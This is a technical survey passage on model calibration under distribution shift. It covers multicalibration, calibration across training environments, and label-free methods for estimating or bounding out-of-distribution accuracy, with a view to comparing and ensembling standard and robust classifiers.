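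An upper bound on calibration error is more useful for ranking models than an upper bound on the error rate, because it limits how far a model's accuracy can be above or below its mean confidence, which we can measure without labels. If models A and B both have an ECE of at most e, each model's accuracy is within e of its mean confidence. A must then be more accurate than B if A's mean confidence is higher by more than 2e.

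On Landcover, the standard model was 6.0 points more confident than the other model, so e would have to be below 3 points, but both models' actual gaps were larger. Three points is 0.0009 in the squared units Oh and colleagues use, and their B is at least 1.

A bound on the difference between two models' calibration gaps could help show which model is more accurate, even when separate bounds on each gap cannot. For example, if both gaps are between 15 and 20 points, neither model is well calibrated, but the gaps differ by at most 5 points. A model whose mean confidence is 6 points higher than the other's would then have to be more accurate.

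### When calibration carries over exactly

More precise results exist for a single model's calibration under covariate shift. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) bounds the OOD calibration error by weighting each ID example by its density ratio. The bound requires the density ratio to be bounded, and this condition fails when the new data contain inputs that the old distribution never produced.

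*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an exact condition instead. A model's calibration carries over from ID to OOD data if and only if, among inputs to which the model gives the same probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same on both.

The first section's example of covariate shift breaks this condition because the model was equally confident on easy and hard inputs, and the hard ones became more common. If its confidence had matched its accuracy on each kind of input (100% on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones), the same shift would have left it calibrated. Its accuracy would still have fallen to 70%, but its mean confidence would have fallen to 70% too.

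The condition depends on the true probability of each class, which is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra output layer trained on in-distribution labels, and train the model to make the two averages match. Calibrating a model within many groups of inputs is another way to prepare for changes in how often each group appears.

The condition covers one model at a time, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. If the average chance of each class among inputs with the same outputs from both models doesn't change under shift, each combination of outputs remains as informative as before. This requirement is stronger than the separate conditions for the two models.

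### An exact formula for graph networks

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts on a social platform, partly by averaging the features of each node's neighbours. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) derives an exact relation between confidence and accuracy for a simple model of this kind. The model has two equally common classes, normally distributed features and a linear classifier calibrated on the original graph.

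The shift changes the graph's homophily, the share of links that join nodes of the same class, from h to h′. Let ρ be the squared strength of the class signal in a node's features divided by the variance of the noise. If each node has many neighbours, the classifier's scale factor on the new graph is:

κ = (2h′ − 1)(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ) / [(2h − 1)(1 + 4h′(1 − h′)ρ)]

With h = 0.8 and ρ = 1, for example:

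| New homophily h′ | Scale factor κ | Accuracy of answers with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | 40% |

This improves on an upper bound because it gives both the direction and the size of the calibration error. It is a case of the factor α/γ² in the previous section's Gaussian model, with α and γ expressed through properties of the graph. A negative factor corresponds to the anticorrelated features in Kumar and colleagues' work.

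In simulations, the formula's predicted temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the best temperatures fitted on labelled data, and an average error of 0.11. Bahi also tested five real graphs after adding noise to the features. A temperature fitted on the original data left ECEs of up to 20.6%, while a single temperature fitted with labels from the noisy data reduced the ECE to between 0.7% and 2.4% on every graph. This supports the assumption that one scale factor can correct nearly all of a model's calibration error after a shift, but it does not test whether the formula predicts that factor on real graphs.

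Bahi's method for finding the temperature without labels was unreliable. On one graph, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 8.5% to 43.2%. Bahi calls the added noise a covariate shift, but the noise also changes the probability of each label given the features, so it is a concept shift as defined in the first section.

The analysis covers one classifier, but the formula extends to two classifiers that use different features of the same nodes. Their factors κ differ only through ρ. When homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6, κ lies between 0.22 and 0.33 for every value of ρ. Both models become badly overconfident, but neither factor is more than 1.5 times the other. In the two-signal model, an ensemble can always beat both members if neither factor is more than twice the other, so this case qualifies. When homophily falls from 0.95 to 0.6, however,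 the ratio can reach 5.

The two-signal model also assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, but here they would not be. Both classifiers average over the same neighbours, so both would tend to misclassify a node whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

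## Calibration over many groups or environments

An exact formula for one kind of shift, like the one for graph networks, helps only if we know how the data will change. Another approach is to calibrate a model on many groups of inputs at once, so that it stays calibrated whichever groups become more common. This works for covariate shift, but concept shift also changes the relation between inputs and labels. Preparing for it takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals, where that relation already varies.

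### Multicalibration

Multicalibration began in 2018 as a fairness requirement. Its purpose was to rule out models that are calibrated on the whole population but systematically wrong about a minority. It applies to forecasts of a yes-or-no event and to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. A forecaster is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, within each group, the cases that receive the same forecast have an average true probability within α of it. (The formal definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group.)

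If an event is certain for half of a group and impossible for the other half, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on the whole group but not multicalibrated if the collection of groups includes the two halves.

The standard algorithm repeatedly patches the forecasts:

1. Start with a forecast of 50% for every case, or with the forecasts of an existing model.
2. Within each group, compare each forecast with how often the event occurred among the cases that received it. Skip sets with very few cases.
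3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the forecasts of all those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs a patch.

In this invented example, the event is that a photograph contains a deer. The three groups are night photographs, forest photographs and all photographs. The four kinds of photograph are equally common.

| | Night, open land | Night, forest | Day, forest | Day, open land | Mean squared distance from the true chance |
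|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a deer | 60% | 90% | 50% | 50% | |
| Starting forecasts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.0425 |
| Patch the night photographs | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0.0113 |
| Patch forest photographs with a 75% forecast | 75% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.0056 |
| Patch night photographs with a 75% forecast | 60% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The algorithm eventually stops, even though a patch for one group can create an error in another, because every patch brings the forecasts closer to the true chances overall. Shifting a share β of the cases by δ lowers the mean squared distance by β × δ², which is 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.031 for the first patch here. The distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so if every patch affects at least 1% of the cases and shifts them by at least 5 points, there can be at most 10,000 patches.

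This argument assumes that we know the exact frequency of the event in each set. With limited data, a patch may fit noise. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), using more groups and finer bins improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error, particularly when the data were split into many small sets. Stopping the algorithm early limited this increase.

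### Why it protects against covariate shift

Let e(x) be the forecast for input x minus the true chance of the event. Covariate shift changes neither of these, so it changes only how often each input occurs. If w(x) is the density ratio, then:

average error on new data = average of w(x) × e(x) on old data

Suppose night photographs become 1.5 times as common and day photographs half as common. If the errors average to zero within each group, the new overall average is also zero, because the shift multiplies each group's errors by a constant.

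A real density ratio will rarely be constant within groups, but we can split it into a part that is constant within each group and a remainder. No error is larger than 1, so the remainder changes the average error by at most the remainder's average size. For example, suppose night photographs make up half of the old data, and half of them become 1.3 times as common while the other half become 1.7 times as common. The remainder is then 0.2 in size on night photographs and zero elsewhere, so the new average error could be as large as 10 percentage points. Adding the two kinds of night photograph as groups would reduce this limit to zero.

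For a classifier, the event is that its answer is right and the forecast is its confidence, so the average error is the overconfidence gap. Multicalibrated confidence therefore keeps the gap small under every covariate shift whose density ratio is close to a weighted sum of the groups. This guarantee does not cover inputs that the old distribution never produced.

The argument uses only the average error in each group, not the error at each level of confidence. The weaker requirement that these group averages are close to zero is called multiaccuracy.

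### Universal adaptability

In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues applied this idea to estimating an average outcome, such as a death rate, in a population without labels. The usual method is propensity scoring. For each new population, a statistician fits a model that predicts whether a person comes from the old population or the new one, converts its output into a density ratio, and reweights the labelled data by that ratio. Kim and colleagues instead train a single predictor on the old population and average its forecasts over any new one.

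They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for every new population, its error exceeds that of the best propensity score in a chosen class by at most β. They prove that if the shift is a covariate shift and the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α when weighted by any density ratio in the class, then β is α plus the average distance between the best-fitting ratio in the class and the true one. Training requires no data from the new population, but for β to be small, the class must contain a density ratio close to the true one.

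Kim and colleagues tested this on two US health surveys with about 20,000 adults each. The first survey had twice the share of people aged 75 or over, and 27.7% of its participants died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the second. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the first survey estimated the second survey's death rate to within 1.1 percentage points, and multicalibration reduced the error to 0.5 points. Over twelve groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, the average size of the error was 2.1 points for the random forest, 1.1 after multicalibration and 1.7 for propensity scores fitted separately to each group. Multicalibration made the random forest worse only for people aged 75 or over.

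A second test, on voting data with artificial shifts, shows how much the choice of groups matters. A predictor patched with linear functions of the inputs remained accurate even under strong shifts. A predictor patched with decision trees did well when the shift followed a decision tree, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic formula.

### Transferring calibration and accuracy

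Universal adaptability concerns a single average over the new population. Ye and Li prove that calibration on a set of groups can also transfer under covariate shift. Suppose the predictor's errors on the old data average to within α of zero on each group, even after weighting by any density ratio in a chosen class. Then its errors on the new data average to within α + d of zero on each group, where d is the distance between the true density ratio and the closest one in the class. For plain groups and yes-or-no events, d is the root mean square difference between the two ratios. The groups can include confidence bins, so the theorem covers calibration as well as multiaccuracy.

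The guarantee is weaker for rare groups because, in this version of multicalibration, the tolerance applies to a group's contribution to the average over the whole population. If new data come entirely from a group that made up 1% of the old data, the density ratio is 100 on that group, and a tolerance of 0.1 points becomes 10 points.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated forecaster has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every new distribution in a given set of covariate shifts. But for a forecaster with ten distinct forecasts, the theorem guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the lowest possible only if the root mean square calibration error is at most about six billionths. Measuring a single frequency that precisely would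 take several quadrillion labelled examples, so the theorem connects multicalibration to accuracy in principle but can't be used to certify a real model.

### What a comparison of two models needs

Multicalibration keeps each model's overconfidence gap small, but a comparison requires only that the two models' gaps stay close to each other.

Let e_A(x) and e_B(x) be each model's confidence at x minus its chance of being right. Under covariate shift, the new difference in gaps is the average of w(x) × [e_A(x) − e_B(x)] on the old data. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and a density ratio always averages 1. Hence:

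new difference in gaps = old difference in gaps + covariance of w(x) with e_A(x) − e_B(x) on old data

Comparing models by mean confidence is therefore as reliable after the shift as before it if the inputs that become more common are not ones where A's error is unusually high or low relative to B's. In this example, the input space has two halves that are equally common in the old data:

| | First half | Second half | Average on old data | Average on new data |
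|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | |
| Error of A, in points | −5 | +5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Error of B, in points | −10 | +10 | 0 | 5 |
| Error of A minus error of B | +5 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Both gaps were zero before the shift. After it, B's gap is 2.5 points larger than A's, and the covariance is −2.5 points. If B's errors were instead +5 and +15 points, each would be 10 points above A's. The shift would then raise A's gap from 0 to 2.5 points and B's from 10 to 12.5, so the difference between them would stay at 10 points. A would no longer be calibrated, and B would not have been calibrated even before the shift, but the shift would not affect the comparison between them.

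The absolute value of the covariance is at most the standard deviation of the density ratio times that of the error difference. In the table this limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and the example reaches it. On Landcover, calibration on ID data brought both models' gaps close to zero, yet the gaps differed by 10.7 points in Africa. If the shift to Africa were a pure covariate shift and the error difference had a standard deviation of 10 points, the density ratio would need a standard deviation above 1, more than twice the 0.5 in the example.

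A large shift can also leave the covariance at zero. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are normally distributed and their mean moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The density ratio is 0.14 at x = −2 and 7.4 at x = 2. But the model's output and the true probability are each the same at x and −x, and the old and new distributions are mirror images, so the calibration error stays the same. The model is still badly calibrated. At x = 1 and x = −1, it gives 75% to a class whose true probability is 50%. If two models are both symmetric in this way, the difference between their gaps also stays the same.

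Similarly, the new difference in accuracy is the old difference plus the covariance of the density ratio with the difference in the models' chances of being right. We can measure mean confidence on new data without labels, so only the part of the change that confidence misses remains unknown. Ranking the models by confidence improves on the old accuracy ranking only if the error difference varies less with the density ratio than the accuracy difference does.

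The formula for accuracy also applies to an ensemble's lead over model B. The new lead is the old lead plus the covariance of the density ratio with the ensemble's advantage over B in the chance of being right. Suppose the ensemble leads B by 6 points on the first half of the old inputs and trails by 2 on the second, for an overall lead of 2 points. If the density ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, the halves make up 25% and 75% of the new data, and the lead falls to 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. To protect an ensemble's lead against covariate shift, we would therefore have to check that lead in many groups, as well as the calibration of the ensemble's members.

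### When the labels change

Under concept shift, multicalibration on groups of inputs guarantees nothing about a single model, but part of the shift's effect cancels when two models are compared. Models that give the same answer are both right or both wrong whatever the label is, so a change in the labels can alter the difference between their gaps only on inputs where they disagree.

Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the new inputs, and the probability of each label given the input changes by at most 20 points. Each model's gap can then change by up to 20 points, but the difference between the gaps can change by at most 0.10 × 40 = 4 points, because on each disagreement one model's chance of being right can rise by 20 points while the other's falls by 20. This limit is less useful when a spurious feature reverses, since a standard and a robust model then tend to disagree often.

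### Calibration in several environments

To prepare for larger changes in the labels, we can calibrate a model separately in several environments. A model calibrated only on pooled data can still have large calibration errors in individual environments. Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), fitted one temperature to a mixture of 76 versions of the ImageNet test set, nearly all of them distorted. The model was well calibrated on the mixture but much less so on individual versions.

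Yu and colleagues fit a temperature in each environment, then train a linear regression to predict a temperature for each new image from the network's features of that image. They tested this on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory experiments, using four experiments for calibration and 14 others for testing. On the test experiments, three network designs had average ECEs of 11.8% to 13.8% with one temperature for all images, and 5.1% to 5.4% with predicted temperatures.

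The difference in ECE between the best and worst of these networks fell from 2.0 points to 0.3. Across four networks on unseen distortions of ImageNet, it fell from 2.5 points to 0.7. This suggests that calibrating in several environments can make models' calibration errors more alike as well as smaller. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from ECEs rather than scale factors and none of the networks was paired with a robust model.

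Wald, Feder and colleagues, in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), use calibration across environments to detect spurious features. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. If the group has equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the prediction looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but it is too high for the first hospital and too low for the second. The classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

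Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if, among cases with the same output, the frequency of each label is the same in every training environment. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, they prove that a single recalibration can make any invariant two-class classifier calibrated in every environment without raising its squared error in any of them.

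### How many environments it takes

The main theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns linear classifiers with two classes and normally distributed features. Some features have the same distribution given the class in every environment. The others are spurious, and their means and covariances vary between environments. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in every other environment of this kind. The theorem excludes sets of environments that are related in special ways, but such relations have probability zero if the environments vary freely.

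A version of the two-signal model shows where the factor of two comes from. The robust signal has mean 1 × label and variance 1. The spurious signal has mean s × label and variance v, both of which depend on the environment. A classifier adds b times the spurious signal to the robust one. The correct log-odds are then 2κ times this score, where

κ = (1 + b × s) / (1 + b² × v)

To be calibrated everywhere, the classifier needs the same κ in every environment. With b = 0, κ is always 1. But two environments can also agree by accident when b is not zero:

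| Environment | s | v | κ with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Second | 2 | 2.67 | 1.2 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

A classifier with b = 0.5 and κ = 1.2 is perfectly calibrated in the first two environments although it uses the spurious signal. In the third, where the signal reverses, its scale factor is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, so it is badly overconfident. Each environment adds one equation in the two unknowns, b and κ. With one spurious feature, three environments are therefore enough to rule out everything except b = 0, unless the three equations happen to share a solution with b ≠ 0.

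Under this requirement, a classifier with 500 spurious features would need more than 1,000 training environments, whereas the images in Camelyon17 come from only five hospitals. For a regression problem in which the causes of the outcome also undergo covariate shift, Wald and colleagues prove a similar result that requires fewer environments. Their number must exceed both the number of spurious features and the number of causes plus two. Both theorems assume unlimited data in each environment, and Wald and colleagues describe them as motivation rather than a full justification of the method.

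### Results on real and artificial shifts

Wald and colleagues tested three ways of recalibrating models on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. The simplest pools the data and fits one non-decreasing curve that maps the model's probabilities to calibrated ones. A robust version chooses the curve that minimises the squared error in the environment where that error is largest. The third, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of the network with a penalty for calibration error in each environment. The table gives accuracies for models trained in the ordinary way.

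| Dataset and test | Original | Pooled curve | Robust curve | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (land use in satellite images), worst unseen region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains on FMoW are the best evidence for calibrating in each environment, because the pooled curve barely helped there. On CivilComments, the pooled curve accounted for 13 of the 17 points gained. With two classes, it can change a prediction only by moving the threshold between them, so most of the gain probably came from a better threshold. On Camelyon17, the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over four training runs, so the nine-point gain there is uncertain.

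A test on Colored MNIST bears more directly on ranking models. In this artificial dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training, but the relation reverses in the test data. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models using three methods and various settings. Models with lower average ECE over the training environments generally had higher OOD accuracy (correlation −0.92).

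This is a rare case in which calibration on training data predicts which models will do better on shifted data. Calibration across environments differs from calibration on a single distribution because a model that uses colour cannot be calibrated in two environments where colour relates differently to the label. A constant forecaster can still have a low ECE in both, so Wald and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the lowest average ECE only among models above a minimum ID accuracy. The dataset is unusually favourable because it has one known spurious feature, whose strength already varies across the training environments.

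### Groups that depend on the label

Wu and colleagues show that one definition covers both multicalibration and calibration across environments. They let a group's weight h depend on the label y as well as the input x. A forecaster is multicalibrated in this extended sense if, among cases with the same forecast v, the average of h(x, y) × (y − v) is zero for every h in a given collection.

To express calibration in one hospital using this condition, let h(x, y) be the probability of the pair (x, y) in that hospital divided by its probability in the pooled data. Weighting the pooled data by h reproduces the hospital's distribution, so the condition with this h means that the forecaster is calibrated there. With one such weight per hospital, extended multicalibration on the pooled data is equivalent to calibration in every hospital.

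Wu and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the mean squared calibration error is at most α for every weight, no remapping of the forecasts could lower the squared error in any of the corresponding environments by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α is 0.0001. The guarantee allows for concept shift, but it only limits the improvement from remapping the forecasts, so a model with different features could still be much more accurate.

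The collection of weights can't be arbitrarily rich. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities always satisfies the condition when weights depend only on inputs, but when they depend on labels, there may be no useful forecaster that does. For example, if h(x, y) = y, then among cases with a calibrated forecast of 70%, the average of y × (y − 0.7) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, not zero. A calibrated forecaster could satisfy the condition only by always forecasting 0% or 100% and always being right, which is impossible if the inputs don't fully determine the labels.

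Wu and colleagues prove that a calibrated forecaster satisfies the calibration condition under a given weighting of the data exactly when that weighting is a weighted sum of density ratios for distributions on which no remapping of its forecasts would improve them. A forecaster calibrated in several training environments is therefore also calibrated on any new distribution that is a weighted sum of them, including every mixture. It may not be calibrated at a hospital whose data are not such a sum.

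### What this offers a pair of models

If two models are calibrated in every training environment, their gaps are zero on any mixture of those environments, so the model with higher mean confidence is more accurate. Both models also have a scale factor of one in each environment. But requiring a standard and a robust model to be calibrated in every environment may defeat the purpose of combining them. In the linear model of Wald and colleagues, calibration in enough environments removes every spurious feature from the standard model, so it loses the evidence that made it better on ID data.

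We could instead require invariance of the pair rather than of each model. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, a forecast can use any features of the input, including the two models' outputs. If the frequency of each class given both outputs is the same in every environment, the same rule for combining the outputs is best in all of them. This rule may not be an equal-weight average, but we could learn it from the training environments and use it on any mixture of them. Like calibration of each model, this requirement fails if a spurious feature makes the standard model's outputs mean different things in different environments.

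Comparing the models' average accuracy requires less than calibration or invariance. Mean confidence and accuracy are both averages, so the gap between them on a mixture of environments is the weighted average of the gaps in each environment. Suppose model A has gaps of 5 and 12 points in two hospitals, and model B has gaps of 4 and 11. Neither model is calibrated or invariant, but A's gap is one point larger than B's in any mixture of the two hospitals. More generally, the difference between two models' gaps on a mixture always lies between the smallest and largest differences in the separate environments, whether the environments differ in their inputs, their labels or both.

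These requirements also need very different amounts of labelled data. The table gives the rough number of labelled cases needed per environment for a standard error of two percentage points. It assumes that each model is right about 80% of the time, that the two have similar confidences, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases.

| Quantity to estimate | Labelled cases |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two models' gaps | 250 |
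| One model's gap | 400 |
| One model's calibration in ten equally full bins | 4,000 |
| Accuracy in each of 100 equally full combinations of the two models' bins | 40,000 |

The difference takes less data to estimate than a single gap because cases where both models are right or both are wrong add little noise. The finer checks need more data as the number of bins grows. The same is true in a theorem by Dong and colleagues on estimating whether calibration carries over, where the bound on the number of cases is proportional to the number of bins divided by the square of the permitted error. Ten bins for each of two models make 100 combinations, so checking the pair's joint outputs takes about ten times as much data as checking one model.

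## Judging models on new data without labels

Calibrating models in several environments takes labelled data from each of them. In a new environment, we often have only the inputs and the models' outputs. We can't tell from these which of two models is more accurate without an assumption about the shift or about how the models make errors.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose models A and B disagree on a share d of the new inputs in a two-class task. A is more accurate than B by d if A's answers on those inputs are all correct, and less accurate by d if they are all wrong. The inputs, answers and confidences are identical in the two cases, so any method that uses only these ranks the models the same way in both and is wrong in at least one.

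More generally, if A is right on a share s of the disagreements, its lead over B is d × (2s − 1). We can measure d from unlabelled data, but not s. Even so, d limits how large the lead can be, so models that disagree on 2% of inputs differ in accuracy by at most two percentage points. If only a few inputs can be labelled, it is best to choose them from the disagreements. When d is 10%, labelling 100 randomly chosen disagreements gives an estimate of A's lead with a standard error of about one percentage point. Matching that precision with inputs chosen at random from the whole dataset would take about 1,000 labels.

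The same problem affects a two-class ensemble's lead over B. Without labels, we can count the disagreements where A is more confident, but not how often A is right in those cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result. Suppose someone knows the old distribution of inputs and labels exactly, and also the new distribution of inputs. They can work out every classifier's new accuracy only if these facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave a single possibility for the new probability of each label given the input. If two possibilities remain, some classifier picks, wherever they differ, a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its accuracy is lower under the first, and the known facts don't determine which possibility is true. The result applies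 to methods that must work for every classifier. Comparing two given models requires less information, because only s is unknown.

No method can therefore work for both covariate shift and label shift. Suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the old data are ill. Model A follows the test, and model B predicts that everyone is ill. In the new data, 74% of the tests are positive. If this is a covariate shift, 80% of patients with a positive test and 20% of those with a negative one are ill, as before. If it is a label shift, 90% of all patients must now be ill. Model A is right for 80% of patients in either case, while model B is right for about 64% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift, so the better model depends on which shift occurred.

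| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 64.4% |
| Label shift | 80% | 90% |

The better model depends on the kind of shift, which the test results don't reveal.

### When covariate shift helps

The argument no longer applies if we know that the shift is a covariate shift and every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. The old labels then determine the probability of each label on the new inputs, so they rule out at least one of the two labellings. We can find any model's accuracy on the new data by weighting each labelled old example by its density ratio, which is the density of its input in the new data divided by the density in the old data.

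Without overlap, the new data can include inputs that the old distribution never produced, and part of the problem returns. If the two models disagree on such inputs in 4% of the new data, A's lead is uncertain by four points in either direction. Entity-30 has unseen sub-categories, so the uncertainty there could cover every disagreement.

Even with overlap, we have to estimate the density ratio, which is difficult for inputs as complex as photographs. We also have to assume covariate shift, since unlabelled data can't confirm it. Reweighting can fail even when the assumption holds, because the estimated weights may be wrong, so Afrin and Shihab don't infer a change in the labels from that failure alone.

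### A confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence, that relies on a different assumption. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples below it equals the model's ID error rate, then estimate the OOD error as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled ID images wrong, and its confidence is below 62% on 100 of the 1,000. If its confidence is below 62% on 240 of 1,000 new images, the estimated OOD error is 24%.

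The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the two kinds of mistake can cancel:

true error − estimated error = share wrong above the threshold − share right below it

On ID data, the share of images the model gets wrong above the threshold equals, by construction, the share it gets right below it. If the model gets 90 of the new images wrong above the threshold and 40 right below it, the true error is 24 + 9 − 4 = 29%. The method therefore requires the two shares to stay equal after the shift, but it doesn't require calibration.

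The table gives the average size of the errors, in percentage points, for three estimates of accuracy. The first uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate, so its error is the size of the overconfidence gap. The second uses the rate at which two training runs disagree as the estimated error rate. For the third, Garg and colleagues applied the threshold to the entropy of the probabilities, which measures their spread. They temperature-scaled all the models on ID data.

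| Shift | Mean confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, new sub-categories | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Entity-30, new sub-categories | 26.3 | 23.2 | 10.6 |

The threshold did best on all five, but its errors on new sub-categories are large compared with the differences we want to detect. For example, Kumar and colleagues' standard and robust models differed by only 2.5 points on Entity-30. The threshold's errors would cancel in a comparison if they were the same for both models, but nothing in the method ensures that they are.

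Garg and colleagues prove that the threshold works in a simple model with two features. One feature always predicts the label, the other is spurious, and the shift changes only how often the spurious feature points to the wrong class. A classifier that uses both makes errors only on inputs where the spurious feature is misleading, and the threshold also falls among those inputs. The shift makes such inputs more or less common without changing what they look like, so the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold rise or fall together. If the shift also stops the reliable feature from taking its most extreme values, the method overestimates accuracy.

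*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance without labels, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It measured how well the predictions ranked the true performances, which is close to what comparing models requires. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. In Bahi's tests on real graphs, the threshold and disagreement methods gave label-free estimates that were far too high. Bahi suggests that graphs are harder because the shift at one node also depends on the shift at its neighbours.

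### Disagreement as an estimate of error

The disagreement method is based on a finding by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. They trained networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points or a different order of examples, and found that two of them disagreed on about as many test inputs as either got wrong. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and different starting points, the average disagreement was 30.7% and the average error was 33.7%. Disagreement could be anything from zero, if the networks make identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never err on the same image.

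Jiang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the ensemble of all possible training runs. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of runs that predict it, rather than an average of the runs' own probabilities. The ensemble is calibrated in their sense if, among inputs where a share q of runs predict a given class, that class is the true label with probability q. If the ensemble is calibrated, the expected disagreement between two random runs equals the expected error of one run.

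The proof for two classes starts with the inputs on which a share q of runs choose class 1. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). By calibration, class 1 is the true label for a share q of these inputs, and a random run is wrong on those with probability 1 − q. On the remaining share, 1 − q, it is wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. For q = 90%, both are 18%. Averaging over all values of q extends the equality to the full set of inputs, which completes the proof.

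For any number of classes, expected disagreement equals expected error under a weaker condition, which requires the ensemble to be calibrated only on average over the classes. If the ensemble violates this condition, the two differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over all classes.

The theorem applies to any distribution on which the ensemble is calibrated, including a shifted one, but a shift can break the calibration without changing the disagreement. Suppose 90% of runs choose class 1 on some new inputs, but class 1 is right for only 70% of those inputs. The runs still disagree 18% of the time, while their error rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

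Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. They also give a shorter proof, showing that expected disagreement is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. The theorem then follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the final version of their paper.

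Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration holds where the estimate would be most useful. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

Results from the same experiment partly address this objection. As disagreement increased, error rose almost linearly with it, and the difference between the two levelled off even though calibration error kept growing. Calibration error sets only a loose upper limit on that difference. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the difference was 3.0 points and the limit was 9.8. Jiang and colleagues also found that disagreement and error were approximately equal under many shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With pretrained networks, the clear exceptions were models trained on photographs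 and tested on cartoons or sketches, and models trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

Disagreement can therefore follow error more closely than the theorem guarantees, but we have no theory of when it does, so we can't tell a shift like CINIC-10 from one like Entity-30, where the estimate was wrong by 23 points. Methods based on agreement on the line assume a linear relation instead of calibration, and that assumption can also fail.

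The theorem covers disagreement between two runs of the same training method, so it does not apply to disagreement between a standard and a robust model. On a two-class task, a disagreement rate of d shows only that the two models' error rates sum to at least d and differ by at most d. We could instead train each model twice, measure how often its two runs disagree, and compare the two rates. The difference between these rates would equal the difference in error if each rate differed from its model's true error by the same amount and in the same direction. This condition restates the average version of relative calibration.

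### Bounds from a worst-case critic

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) aims for an upper bound on OOD error rather than an estimate. A model's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so its OOD error equals its ID error plus a discrepancy, which is the disagreement rate on OOD data minus the rate on ID data. The discrepancy is unknown without OOD labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for its largest plausible value.

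To find it, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on ID data and disagree with it on OOD data. The critic is linear and uses only the model's internal features or its logits. Their main assumption is that the true labels produce no larger discrepancy than the critic does. With high probability, it follows that:

OOD error ≤ ID error + critic's discrepancy + sampling allowance

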